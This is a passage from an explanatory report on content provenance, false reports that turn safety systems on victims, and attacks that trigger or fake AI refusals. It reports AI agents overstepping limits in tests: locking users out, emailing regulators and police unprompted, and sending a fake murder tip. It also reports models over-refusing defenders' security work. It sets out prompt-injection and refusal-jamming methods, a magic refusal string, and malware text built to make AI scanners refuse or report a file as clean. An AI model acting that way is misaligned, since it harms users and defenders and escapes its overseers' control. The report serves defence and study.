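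A content credential is a signed record attached to a file. It follows an open standard called C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The record states where an image came from and may list later edits. A camera or program uses a private key to sign both the record and a digital fingerprint of the image. If somebody changes the image, the fingerprint no longer matches. A certificate identifies who holds the key.

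Claude attaches these credentials to the image files it produces, such as PNGs and JPGs. A forger can't learn to imitate the signature by collecting thousands of examples, as he might with a watermark. He also can't copy the note onto another picture, because the fingerprint wouldn't match.

Content credentials are easy to remove. They are stored in the file's metadata, the information saved alongside the picture, so a screenshot doesn't copy them. Most pictures online have no credential, so viewers can infer little about a picture from a missing one.

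A valid credential from a camera shows that the camera recorded the image, but the photographer may have pointed the camera at a screen showing a fake.

### The flying pug

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that added content credentials to its Z6III camera, as part of a service meant mainly for media organisations and others who need a high level of trust. Eight days later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that a photographer, Adam Horshack, had got the camera to sign pictures it hadn't taken.

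The Nikon Z6 III had a mode that combined several exposures into one picture. The mode accepted an image from another source as one of the exposures, and the camera signed the result as its own. Horshack's first test picture bore the words "Hacked by Horshack!" and passed an official online verification tool. He later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that the signed picture was an exact digital copy of the AI image, so it had none of the flaws that might give away a photograph of a screen.

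Horshack deliberately triggered a genuine Nikon signature rather than forging one. As with Lingo Telecom's robocalls, the fault was that the signer signed something it should have rejected.

When Nikon suspended the service, customers could no longer install new certificates, but cameras that already had one could go on signing. Nikon then told registered customers that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* and Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Once a certificate is revoked, checkers should stop trusting it. Revocation was probably the only safe choice, since a checker couldn't tell the signature on the pug image from one on a genuine photograph, but it also cast doubt on the genuine photographs that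 customers had signed.

Revocation works only if the software verifying a picture checks for it. heise online's *Photo news* reports that other verification sites continued to accept the fake pictures. A newspaper could therefore have rejected the pug picture on one site while a reader confirmed it on another. Nikon couldn't fix this alone, because it didn't run those sites.

### Using both marks on one picture

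Credentials and watermarks fail in different ways, so companies have started combining them. Since May 2026, OpenAI has added SynthID watermarks to images that already carry C2PA credentials. If a screenshot removes the credential, the watermark may still show where the image came from. An image with only a watermark deserves more caution, however, because a forger may have copied the watermark onto an image that never had a credential.

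The combination can also help a photographer whose genuine picture someone has tried to discredit with a false AI watermark. Adding the watermark changes the image, so the altered copy no longer matches the camera's signature. The photographer can produce the original file, which has a valid signature and no watermark. If a picture has both a valid camera signature and a real AI watermark, the watermark was there before the camera signed, which would suggest a trick like Horshack's or a photograph of a screen.

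Text has no equivalent protection. A company can sign a document, but the signature is lost when someone copies a paragraph into a message. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. A company accused of producing a marked text might do better to search its own records for the original answer, if it has kept them. That could reveal the change from 5 mg to 50 mg, which the watermark can't, but it would also require storing users' questions and the model's answers.

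## False reports that turn safety powers on a victim

A false report can lead armed police to surround a victim's house, a phone company to hand over their address, or a bank to freeze their account. Police, phone companies and banks can act quickly on little evidence because, if they waited for proof, someone could lose their life or savings. Anyone who knows which reports get a quick response can file a false one against someone else.

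### Armed police at the door

Swatting is making a false emergency call to send armed police to a victim's address. The name comes from SWAT teams, the heavily armed units that American police send to shootings and sieges. The caller describes something urgent, such as a hostage-taking, and the dispatcher can't see inside the house to check. Officers arrive expecting a gunman, and the residents don't know why they have come. According to a news report republished by the office of US Rep. Kustoff, residents may try to defend themselves, which also endangers the officers.

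In swatting, someone deliberately makes a false report to send police to a victim. The police are genuine, so the victim can't detect the lie by checking the officers' badges.

Swatters traditionally targeted private individuals they disliked. In a 2026 alert, the FBI describes a shift towards schools, hospitals, places of worship and government buildings, often many at once.

Data on these incidents is poor. The FBI had no public yearly count when Kustoff's office posted the report, though a new database had logged more than 300 incidents between May and September 2023, a rate of about 720 a year. A former FBI agent quoted by Fox News had estimated over 1,000 for 2019, up from 400 in 2011. The lower rate in 2023 probably reflects gaps in the new database more than a real decline.

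Prosecutions can take years. SC Media's *Man sentenced for role in swatting attacks* (2026) describes Callum Dare, a Welsh administrator of Doxbin, a site used to expose people's private details. Dare encouraged and helped people who made hoax calls, though he made none himself, and shared montages of emergency services responding to hoaxes. One hoax, about nail bombs and hostages at a Cardiff hotel, emptied a busy street. The FBI alerted South Wales Police in 2019, and Dare was sentenced to prison in July 2026.

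According to the FBI, a call may be a hoax if nobody else reports the emergency, if it comes from abroad or over the internet, or if the caller mispronounces street names, sounds calm or seems to be reading a script. The FBI advises weighing these signs together, which is wise because each also fits some honest callers. A tourist who is the only witness to a shooting may well get the street name wrong. It therefore seems safer to use the signs to decide how officers approach a house than to decide whether they go.

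### Posing as police to get someone's data

US police normally need a warrant or subpoena to get a user's details from a technology company. If someone may be about to die, police can send an emergency data request instead. The security news site Krebs on Security (2022) explains that these requests largely bypass official review and need no court documents.

A criminal can forge such a request by breaking into a police officer's email account, or registering an address that looks like a police one, and writing to the company about a supposed kidnapping. The employee sees a police address and a life in danger, and may send the data. An FBI notice describes requests from December 2023 in which the sender warned that a person would "suffer greatly or die" unless the company answered immediately. Krebs on Security (2024) reported in November that the FBI had warned of a rise in criminal forum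 posts on the method and in sales of stolen police email logins.

Some forgeries have worked without a police email address. Verizon gave a victim's address and phone logs to an alleged stalker who wrote from an ordinary ProtonMail account, according to 404 Media. He threatened the victim, then drove with a knife to where he believed they lived. PayPal refused a more polished forgery, an international legal request about child trafficking that included a case number and a legal code.

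In March 2023, US prosecutors charged two men with hacking a Drug Enforcement Administration portal that connects to 16 federal databases. Krebs on Security reported that both allegedly belonged to a group specialising in fake emergency requests.

Companies are moving from email to vetted online portals for legal requests, according to TechRadar's *Hackers posing as law enforcement are tricking Big Tech*. OpenAI takes requests from government agencies through one called Kodex. A portal should stop requests from lookalike email addresses, but a criminal who controls a real officer's email may be able to reset the officer's portal password.

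Judging by OpenAI's own figures, a company can be strict about emergency requests. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of ten emergency requests, compared with 62 of 75 requests for the content of conversations made through the ordinary legal route. We can't tell how many of the nine unsuccessful emergency requests were forgeries, or whether any came from police trying to find a real victim. OpenAI received 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page, but the number of other requests grew almost as fast.

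Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill in 2021 that would make US courts digitally sign surveillance orders. Route Fifty's *Compromised Email Behind Fake Emergency Data Requests* (2022) presents the bill as a response to fake emergency requests. The signatures would help expose forged warrants, but an emergency request has no court order to sign. To sign those requests, police departments would need their own keys, and a criminal who had hacked an officer's computer might be able to use those too.

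The security writer Bruce Schneier has long argued that criminals will use any way around encryption built for the police. In *Criminals Exploiting FBI Emergency Data Requests*, he says he thinks the same is true of ways around the courts. He is right about the risk, but without emergency requests, police searching for a kidnapped child would have to wait for a judge. Wyden, too, said that nobody wants companies to refuse legitimate requests when someone is in danger.

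### Locking out the owner

Locking someone's account is less frightening than sending armed police to their home, but it is usually much easier to provoke. If a website locks an account for 30 minutes after five wrong passwords, a simple program can keep the owner out all day with 240 wrong guesses. The website can reduce the damage by locking out only unfamiliar devices, so the owner can still log in from their usual phone, but this doesn't help an owner who has just bought a new one.

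A caller who poses as a bank customer and reports a card stolen may get it blocked, since the bank wants to stop a thief from spending. On a social network, a group can falsely report somebody's posts until an automated system suspends the account. Services rarely say how many blocks and suspensions began with false reports, so it is hard to know how common the abuse is.

### When an AI company calls the police

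AI companies now have similar powers over their users. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company handles conversations about violence. Automated systems flag a conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context. If the reviewer finds a serious breach of the rules, OpenAI aims to ban all of the user's accounts immediately. The user can appeal. The most worrying cases go to a deeper investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

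Suppose 200 of a chatbot's 200 million users are planning violence, and an automated check flags 90% of them but only one in 10,000 of the other users. It flags 180 dangerous people and about 20,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in 100 is right, so people need to review the flags.

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company gave no breakdown by outcome, so it's unclear from the figure how many of the people referred were dangerous. It plans to publish a fuller report in early 2027. It also said ChatGPT would be able to end chats that fixate on violence, and that it might temporarily pause an account after repeated cases.

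The argument for acting quickly rests heavily on a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the perpetrator's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, told Canada's AI minister that reviewers at the time saw no credible and imminent planning. The ban achieved little, since the perpetrator had a second account. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police, so that a user need not mention a target, a method or a date. O'Leary wrote that it would refer the same account today. We can't know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting, but it would have given the police a chance to intervene.

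A Florida case shows how police can check what an AI company tells them. OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old man who had described to ChatGPT plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on USA Today. Police visited the woman, who had saved many of his harassing and threatening messages. Detectives compared her screenshots with the chat logs and arrested him about six days after the sheriff's office received the logs, according to 凤凰网's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026). In August 2026 he pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation.

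Other cases have relied more on the chat itself. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a man who told Claude on a Friday in August that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic called the San Francisco police the following Tuesday. The man later said he had been joking, and as of early September police had not arrested or charged him. About six weeks later, a Florida woman told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office and then that she had a new gun. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that she faces a felony charge and told investigators she used Claude like a diary. In December, Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* described a police visit to a man in South Korea who had threatened Anthropic's headquarters. Police found nothing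 dangerous.

A joke and a diary entry differ from a false report because the user did type the words, and Anthropic could hardly have ignored them. But Brinsa objects that Anthropic publishes no threshold for calling the police, so outsiders can't judge whether it applied one consistently.

Companies also have a stronger incentive to report too much than too little. The law professor Eric Goldman, quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*, says companies face significant liability if they stay silent and a crime follows. A mistaken referral mostly harms the user.

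### If somebody else typed the words

Criminals have repeatedly used false emergency calls and forged data requests to harm people. Framing someone through a chatbot is still hypothetical, since none of the referrals described above is known to have involved an impostor. Futurism raised the possibility in 2025, asking how OpenAI would stop swatters from making violent threats while posing as someone else.

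Triggering a false report against someone wouldn't take much skill. An abusive partner could pick up an unlocked phone and type threats over several evenings, or somebody could open an account in the victim's name. Human reviewers are good at removing accidental false positives, such as a novelist's murder scene, but much worse at spotting words written to convince them. Looser reporting criteria also help the impostor, who no longer needs to invent a target or a date.

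You can't tell who is typing from the account's name, just as you can't tell who is calling from a phone number. A login from a new device or a sudden change in writing style may suggest an impostor, but there is no new device if a partner uses the victim's own phone. Evidence from outside the chat is more useful. In the Florida case, someone who only typed threats into the man's account would not have put months of messages on his former girlfriend's phone.

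Police can look for such evidence only if they know what the user supposedly said. Anthropic gave the San Francisco police no transcripts, according to Common Dreams, so officers had to rely on the company's judgement. The Florida logs contained the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, which could have shown whether a conversation was role play. Sharing whole conversations would expose more private material, but that seems justified once a company has decided to send police to someone's home.

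### Planted evidence and AI whistleblowers

In those cases, people at the company decided to call the police. An AI agent with email access could do so itself. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, describes scenarios in which testers gave the model control of a computer's command line and told it to take initiative. When it found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, it frequently locked them out of systems or emailed the press and law enforcement. In one example, it wrote to US regulators about apparently falsified drug trials.

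These were artificial tests, and Claude can't email anyone from an ordinary chat. But the model's only evidence was what was in the files. A rival who planted forged trial results in a company's shared folder could, in principle, get the company's own agent to report the company to the regulator. The report would be more believable because it came from inside the company. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card that this behaviour could misfire if users give the model incomplete or misleading information.

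An agent can also send a false report without any attacker. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude models did this during tests. In September 2026, a user claimed that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their Gmail account without permission, according to *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Nobody appears to have confirmed the claim.

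An agent that suspects fraud could tell a named person at the company instead. That person could check whether the documents were real, but might also be committing the fraud. A compliance officer outside the team would be a better choice than the user who gave the agent its task.

### Acting first and checking soon after

How much evidence an organisation needs depends on how easily it can undo a mistake. Suppose a bank hears that a thief is emptying a customer's account. If the report is true, waiting to check costs the customer $5,000. If it is false, freezing the account costs the customer H. With p as the chance that the report is true, freezing first is better if

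p × $5,000 > (1 − p) × H.

If the bank can lift a mistaken freeze within an hour, H might be $20, and the bank should act on any report with more than a 0.4% chance of being true. Barclays warned Mrs Philipp that its review might last ten days. If a freeze lasts that long, H could be $2,000, and the bank should act only if the chance is above 29%.

If a bank can quickly lift a mistaken freeze, it can act on weak evidence without doing much harm, but this also makes it easy for an attacker to repeat false reports. A hundred one-hour freezes would harm the customer as much as one long freeze. If the bank starts to ignore reports about that customer, the attacker can empty the account.

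Some actions can't be undone, such as Verizon's release of an address. A company that gets an emergency request could save a copy of the data immediately, so that nobody can delete it, and release it only after calling the police department on a number it already has. The check would take minutes if someone answers. OpenAI has promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police to speed up its referrals, and the same contacts could help each side verify messages from the other.

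OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* explains that adults can nominate someone to be alerted if the user seems to be at serious risk of suicide. The contact must accept the role in advance. ChatGPT tells the user about a possible alert before a reviewer sees the conversation, and the alert gives only the general reason, without any transcript. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) says that a person reviews every alert and that OpenAI aims to do this within an hour.

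If someone else typed the words, the likely result is an awkward phone call from a friend, so a false alarm does the least harm with this AI alert. But an impostor who is still using the account may see ChatGPT's notice instead of the user, and a controlling partner may have pressed the user to nominate them.

This approach is harder to apply to threats against others, because warning a user about a police referral could prompt a real attacker to act sooner. Police can still speak to the person before deciding whether to make an arrest. After a ban, the company can soon hear the user's side, as OpenAI's appeals allow. But a framed user needs to see the messages to show that they were somewhere else when someone sent them.

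Penalties can deter false reports if the police can find the person responsible. Kentucky raised its penalties in 2022 and lets courts order offenders to repay the agencies and people they harmed. But swatters hide their identities with internet calls and foreign connections, and Dare's case took about seven years. The law also has to spare people who report a danger in good faith but are mistaken. Otherwise, a neighbour who hears screaming may decide not to call.

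## AI refusals set off or faked by attackers

An attacker may be able to make an AI system refuse just by getting words that trigger a refusal into the text it reads. The attacker may not have to convince anyone, whereas a swatter has to convince a dispatcher and someone who frames a chatbot user has to convince a reviewer.

A refusal can come from the model's training, from a guardrail that checks the input, or from one that checks the output as the model generates it and cuts the answer short. All three assess text without identifying its source, because a user's request and the documents it concerns arrive as one stream. One malicious email may therefore stop Gemini from summarising a whole batch of emails, even though the user did nothing wrong.

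Planted text can cause a refusal without being dangerous, because models learn to refuse from examples of harmful requests and then refuse things that resemble them. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that even a model also trained on ordinary harmless requests can still refuse many harmless questions that are close in meaning to the harmful examples. An attacker can add words that make someone's harmless request more similar to those examples.

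### Getting harmless requests blocked

Most research on attacking safeguards concerns jailbreaks, which get harmful requests through. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) studied four kinds of attacker who try to get harmless requests blocked, a threat they say earlier research had overlooked.

The best-informed attacker knows how the safeguard works internally and can add text to the victim's requests, for example by changing the template that the victim's software wraps around each question. A less informed attacker can also add text but sees only the target's responses. A third can't change the requests and instead adds bad examples to the data used for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a task. The last trains the model to refuse when a chosen phrase appears, then adds that phrase to the victim's requests.

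The table shows the share of harmless requests that each attack blocked. Llama Guard 3 is a guardrail model from Meta that anyone can download, and the other two are OpenAI models. In the first two rows, the added text came at the end of each request.

| Attack | Llama Guard 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Added text, safeguard's workings known | 98.8% | – | – |
| Added text, only responses visible | 85.1% | 52.7% | 15.5% |
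| Bad training examples | – | 57.4% | 2.3% |
| Bad training examples plus a chosen phrase | – | 77.8% | 12.5% |

A version of the added text that used only English words averaged 30 characters and still made Llama Guard 3 block 97.4% of requests. The attack in the last row took only 20 training examples, and its phrase was a polite instruction that would not look suspicious.

GPT-4o resisted the attacks much better than GPT-3.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its stronger reasoning helped, but this is a guess, and GPT-4o isn't usually classed as a reasoning model. Attacks transferred poorly between unrelated systems. Text designed for Llama Guard 3 caused its predecessor to block 65.8% of requests and GPT-4o to block only 0.7%.

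These attacks need access that most attackers don't have. Someone who can change the victim's software could simply break it, but people would then look for a fault. If the AI model repeatedly refuses requests instead, the victim may assume it is overcautious, complain to the AI company and never check the template.

Better defences against jailbreaks won't necessarily solve the problem. The researchers tried two, and both made the attack less effective but left the guardrails catching fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocking more than 10% of harmless ones.

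Attackers can also slow a guardrail down instead of triggering it. Some AI agents wait for a second language model to approve each action. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, found that planted text could make this approval take up to 148 times as long as usual. If the system sets a time limit, it must still either allow the unapproved action or block it when time runs out, and either may suit the attacker.

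### Documents that stop an assistant from answering

If an assistant reads documents that strangers can write, an attacker doesn't need access to anyone's software. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection for the few documents most relevant to a question and a language model answers from them. The collection may include web pages, reviews or customer complaints.

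Suppose a hotel has bedbugs and several guests have said so online. The owner can't delete their reviews but can post one designed to make an AI assistant refuse to answer. If the assistant retrieves that review and refuses, travellers won't hear about the bedbugs and probably won't suspect anything. A refusal, unlike a false answer, contains no claim they could check against other sources.

In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) use the term "jamming" for planting a document that stops a model from answering a question. They added one such document per question to collections of millions. This stopped six open models from answering between 28% and 73% of the questions they had answered before, depending on the model and set-up.

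The attack had serious limits. Documents designed for these small models blocked at most 13% of answers from larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Much of the planted text was gibberish, so software that measures how natural a text looks could usually spot it. Rewording the user's question also cut the attack's success rate to 16% or less. This made the assistants fail on some questions they could previously answer, but helped them with about as many others.

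Shafran and colleagues also checked whether three small models' places in a public trustworthiness ranking were related to how easily they could be jammed. Llama-2-7B, the highest-ranked of the three, was the easiest to jam. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and other safety rankings matched the results less closely. Still, it makes sense that attackers could more easily trigger refusals in a model that already refuses readily.

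Newer attacks have overcome several of these limits. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, planted readable documents that made the subject of a harmless question look risky. A single document made OpenAI's GPT-5.2 decline between 68.5% and 94.5% of questions, depending on the collection. The older jamming method reached at most 25.2% against the same model.

GPT-5.2 wrote the planted documents used against it, which may have made it an easier target. But the documents also worked on eight other models, at rates from 46% to 86%. They contained no instructions, so a prompt injection filter caught few of them. With the filter on, GPT-5.2 still declined at least 67.8% of questions in each collection.

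Documents refined only against a small open model stopped GPT-5.2 from answering 83.3% of the questions in one collection. Li and colleagues think the attack transfers because companies train their models to be cautious about much the same subjects. Their count includes replies in which the model said it was unable to answer, so some of the "refusals" may reflect confusion more than caution. Either kind of reply would serve an attacker, but the attacker would have to guess what users will ask, because each document targets one question.

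Harmful documents can also cause refusals that nobody intended. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, gave models harmless questions along with retrieved documents, many of which contained harmful text. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the questions and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%, so the refusal rate can depend heavily on the model.

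Maskey and colleagues then adjusted each model's internal activity to look more like its activity when it answers safe questions. Refusals of harmless questions fell to 4.3% for Llama and to zero for Qwen. The researchers say the adjustment preserves legitimate refusals, but these figures don't cover harmful questions, which the adjusted models might also answer more often.

### A test string that strangers could use

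Developers who build products on Claude need to know what their software will do if an answer stops halfway. Anthropic documented a special string of characters that caused a refusal, so developers could test this without the awkwardness of writing a forbidden request each time.

The string could also work when it came from somebody else. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that an attacker could put it in a support ticket, a wiki page or an error log that Claude would later read. If the software kept the text in the conversation's history, Claude would refuse every later message until somebody removed it. A customer could also put the string in his own messages to stop a Claude-based system from checking them for rule-breaking. Frichette also links to a report of malware that used the string.

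Other people used the string to keep Claude away from their work. The blogger Aphyr, fed up with AI-generated spam, added it to every page of a personal website. When Aphyr then asked Claude about a page, the chat paused with a notice about safety filters. One reader wondered whether the string would stop Claude from working on his code. Another complained that publicising the trick would lead someone to write a tool that removed the string.

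A website owner may have good reasons to use a string that makes the site's pages unreadable to Claude. But a rival who can post on the site might have added the same string, and neither Claude nor its user could have told who had put it there.

According to Frichette, Anthropic had patched this behaviour by May 2026 and the string no longer worked. One of Aphyr's readers had predicted that Anthropic would accept the string only in a part of the request reserved for the developer. That would be a sensible design for any such test, because developers could still trigger a refusal on purpose without letting strangers do the same.

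### Malware that begins with weapons text

In June 2026, criminals tried to use AI refusals to hide malware. In a campaign known as Shai-Hulud, they had been slipping malicious code into public software packages since September 2025. Programmers download these packages from sites such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python) and build them into their own programs.

A variant called Hades targeted packages for biology and AI work. SC Media reports that the security company Socket found 37 malicious files across 19 packages in the first wave. The malware stole login credentials and access keys from the computers of people who installed it.

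Its main file began with a long comment, which is text that programmers normally write for human readers and that the computer skips. The comment asked for help making biological and nuclear weapons. Many companies now use language models to check new packages for malware, and a model would read the comment before it reached the code.

Socket thought the comment was probably meant to make the model refuse to analyse the file. OSV's *Malicious code in pyphetools (PyPI)* (2026), a record in a public vulnerability database, gives the same explanation. Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) also describes the comment as an effort to stop automatic AI analysis.

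Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* cites a different account from the security company StepSecurity, in which the opening text contained instructions for the model to ignore the code below and report the package as clean. The two accounts are compatible, since one passage could attempt both tricks, and the criminals would benefit from either result.

Socket's researchers cautioned that this was "not a magical bypass". Conventional tools that look for suspicious patterns in code still worked, because they don't respond to requests. The main danger was to companies that relied on a language model as their first check.

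### Testing one file on several models

*The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes how the security company JFrog tested a similar file from the campaign on several models. Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis in its chatbot, in the Claude Code programming agent and over the API, the connection through which other software uses the model. Google's Gemini chatbot detected the malware, but a guardrail blocked Gemini's response over the API. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a copy of Qwen running on a local computer read the whole file and reported both the malware and the planted text.

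The blocked models could find the malware. Cohen saw their responses begin to describe the suspicious code before a guardrail replaced them with a refusal. The Gemini result is a particular problem for buyers, because a company that tested the file in the chatbot would have been reassured, but would then have got no analysis from a scanner built on the API.

This test covered one file on particular settings, which companies may have changed since. An earlier experiment gave a different result for Claude. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) added weapons-related text and other inert passages to harmless code and gave it to Claude Opus 4.6. The model dismissed the additions as unused code or prompt injection in all seven tests, but it refused when the code contained functions that worked like malware.

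Anthropic's guardrails may have become stricter between the two experiments, or the JFrog file may have contained more alarming text. Guzmán Lorenzo's refusal figures may be inaccurate because a program counted refusals by looking for words such as "malware" and "compromised", which would also appear in a useful warning. But the author checked ten runs by hand and found that the program had judged them correctly.

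Honest programmers may want to cause refusals too. *Acoda* (2026) proposes doing so to stop AI models from analysing code that its owner wants to protect. In a small trial on two older models, fewer than half of the attempts worked. If the practice spreads, more harmless files will trigger refusals from scanners.

### Counting a refusal as a pass

A malware scanner can find a file harmful, find it harmless or reach no verdict. Weapons text planted in a file can stop the analysis, but it can't make the scanner approve the file. The attack works only if the surrounding software was built to treat a refusal as a pass, as it does when it checks only whether the scanner reported a problem.

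In a hypothetical example, a company scans 10,000 packages, ten of which contain malware, and all ten carry text that makes the scanner refuse. The scanner also refuses 1% of the harmless packages, or about 100. If the company counts refusals as passes, it lets in all ten malicious packages and ignores the information that narrowed them down to about 110 candidates.

If the company sets the refused packages aside instead, it has about 110 to examine. Malware is about 90 times more common among these packages (one in 11) than among all the packages it scanned (one in 1,000), so the text meant to hide the malware makes it easier to find.

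Zscaler therefore advises companies to escalate, and never clear, any file that a scanner refuses to analyse. Cohen recommends sending such files to conventional tools, an isolated test computer or a person. He also suggests treating planted text as evidence that the file is malicious, whatever the scanner concludes.

Attackers can also exploit a system that fails closed by holding refused files. Someone who uploaded 5,000 harmless packages containing text that triggers refusals could overwhelm the reviewers. Conventional tools should probably examine the refused packages first, since these tools need little compute and the text doesn't stop them. Automatically rejecting every package that mentions weapons would be too crude, because software for testing guardrails may need to contain such text.

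### Faked refusals

Software has to recognise refusals before it can handle them properly. Searching replies for an apology works badly because models decline in many ways. Shafran and colleagues found that one refusal was much closer in wording and meaning to the model's normal answer than to the standard refusal they had aimed for. They had to use another language model to judge which replies were refusals.

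Refusals are also easy to fake. Anyone can write "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" in a document, and a prompt injection may get a model to repeat it, much as hidden text put a false warning into Gemini's email summary. A manufacturer could try to make a shopping assistant say that safety rules prevent it from discussing a product's faults. Customers would then blame the AI company's rules instead of the manufacturer.

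A status field, a label that the provider's software attaches to a response separately from the text, is harder to fake. According to Anthropic's documentation from September 2025, if a guardrail stops Claude partway through an answer, the field that gives the reason for stopping is set to "refusal". The response contains no apology, so the developer's software has to read the field and tell the user what happened. Any words an attacker puts into a document go into the model's input and can't directly fill in the field.

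A status field helps detect forged refusals, but it doesn't stop attackers from deliberately triggering genuine ones. The test string produced a genuine "refusal" in the field, even if a stranger had planted the string. A company that passes responses from the provider to the customer could also alter the field, unless the provider signed it.

The field also didn't cover every refusal. When an input failed Anthropic's initial checks, the developer's software received an error code instead. The model's own refusals arrived as ordinary text, so software that checked only the field would have treated them as answers. Anthropic said it planned to extend the field to other kinds of refusal.

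A scanner can avoid much of this problem by requiring a definite verdict. If it passes a file only when the model returns "harmless" in a fixed format, an apology, an error code or a half-finished answer will lead to further checks. But a prompt injection like the one StepSecurity described could still get the model to return "harmless", so the format can't replace the conventional tools.

### Silent and visible interventions

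Sometimes a provider intervenes without refusing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that passed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. Anthropic disclosed this in the 319-page safety document published with the model, but users could not tell from the answers they received. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how AI researchers objected.

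Within days, Anthropic said it would make the switch visible every time and give API customers a reason for each refusal. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction itself, which it said was partly meant to stop foreign adversaries from eroding the US lead in AI. It also said most programming and machine-learning work would be unaffected.

If an attacker could trigger a silent intervention with planted text, the victim would get worse answers with no sign of the intervention and no reason to look for the text. A visible notice would at least give the victim a reason to investigate. There is no evidence that anyone exploited Fable 5 in this way.

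Showing users when a guardrail has intervened also shows attackers when their text has worked. The original jamming method relied on seeing how the target responded to each attempt, but Li and colleagues succeeded without any feedback from the target. Hiding interventions would therefore stop only some attackers, and it would leave every honest user uninformed. A provider could compromise by naming the general subject of concern without revealing which words set off the guardrail.

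### When defenders need dangerous text

Security staff often need to discuss attacks in order to stop them. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from a US competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%.

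The models were least helpful with some of the most important work, refusing 34.3% of requests to analyse malware and 43.8% of requests for help with making systems harder to attack. These figures count vague advice as refusal, so they overstate how often the models flatly declined, though vague advice is of little use to someone trying to remove an intruder.

The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the others. People may be more likely to mention authorisation when a request sounds bad, which could account for some of the gap. But when the researchers reworded requests to remove the mention of authorisation, refusals fell to 13.7%, so mentioning it probably caused some of the refusals.

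An attacker can type the same sentence, so it is understandable for the models to treat it as suspicious, but this leaves an honest defender without a good way to explain the request. Campbell and colleagues warn that the problem could be worse for an AI agent working alone, which might be refused, leave a system exposed and report that it had finished the job.

Even an article about these attacks can set off a model's safeguards. In *Exploiting Thoughtcrime in LLMs*, Dan Q shows Claude's safeguards flagging a request to summarise an article about malware that contains weapons text.

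Campbell and colleagues argue that strict guardrails put defenders at a disadvantage, because attackers can use models that have none. This is a good argument when the unrestricted models are nearly as capable, but a weaker one when the best models are much better at finding ways into computer systems, since attackers will want to use those too. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a discussion of refusal policy by the AI security company Irregular, notes that the same question about exploiting a software flaw may come from a researcher or a criminal.

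Guardrails may also be why defenders can use a powerful model at all. Anthropic had held back models of Fable 5's class partly because they were so good at getting past cybersecurity defences. An executive told Fortune that the company felt comfortable releasing Fable 5 because it had more confidence in its guardrails. Defenders may reasonably prefer a model that sometimes refuses to one that Anthropic doesn't release.

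Stricter checks on individual requests don't always add much safety. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* points out that attackers can split a harmful job into parts that each look harmless. A guardrail could then let the attacker's requests through while blocking a defender who pastes in the whole malicious file.

Malware scanning seems a good place to relax the checks on input. A scanner needs to return only a verdict and a short explanation, so a provider could let the model read almost anything and strictly limit what it writes. The provider would still need to know that a request came from a real scanner, and a claim in the request itself wouldn't prove it.

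## How an AI model can tell who is giving it instructions

Suppose a building firm uses an AI agent to pay its bills. The agent's developer has told it to pay only into approved suppliers' accounts. The firm's bookkeeper asks it to pay this month's invoices. One of the invoices it opens contains a paragraph posing as a safety notice from the developer. As in the "safe account" scam, the notice warns that criminals have got into the suppliers' bank accounts and directs payments to a new account.

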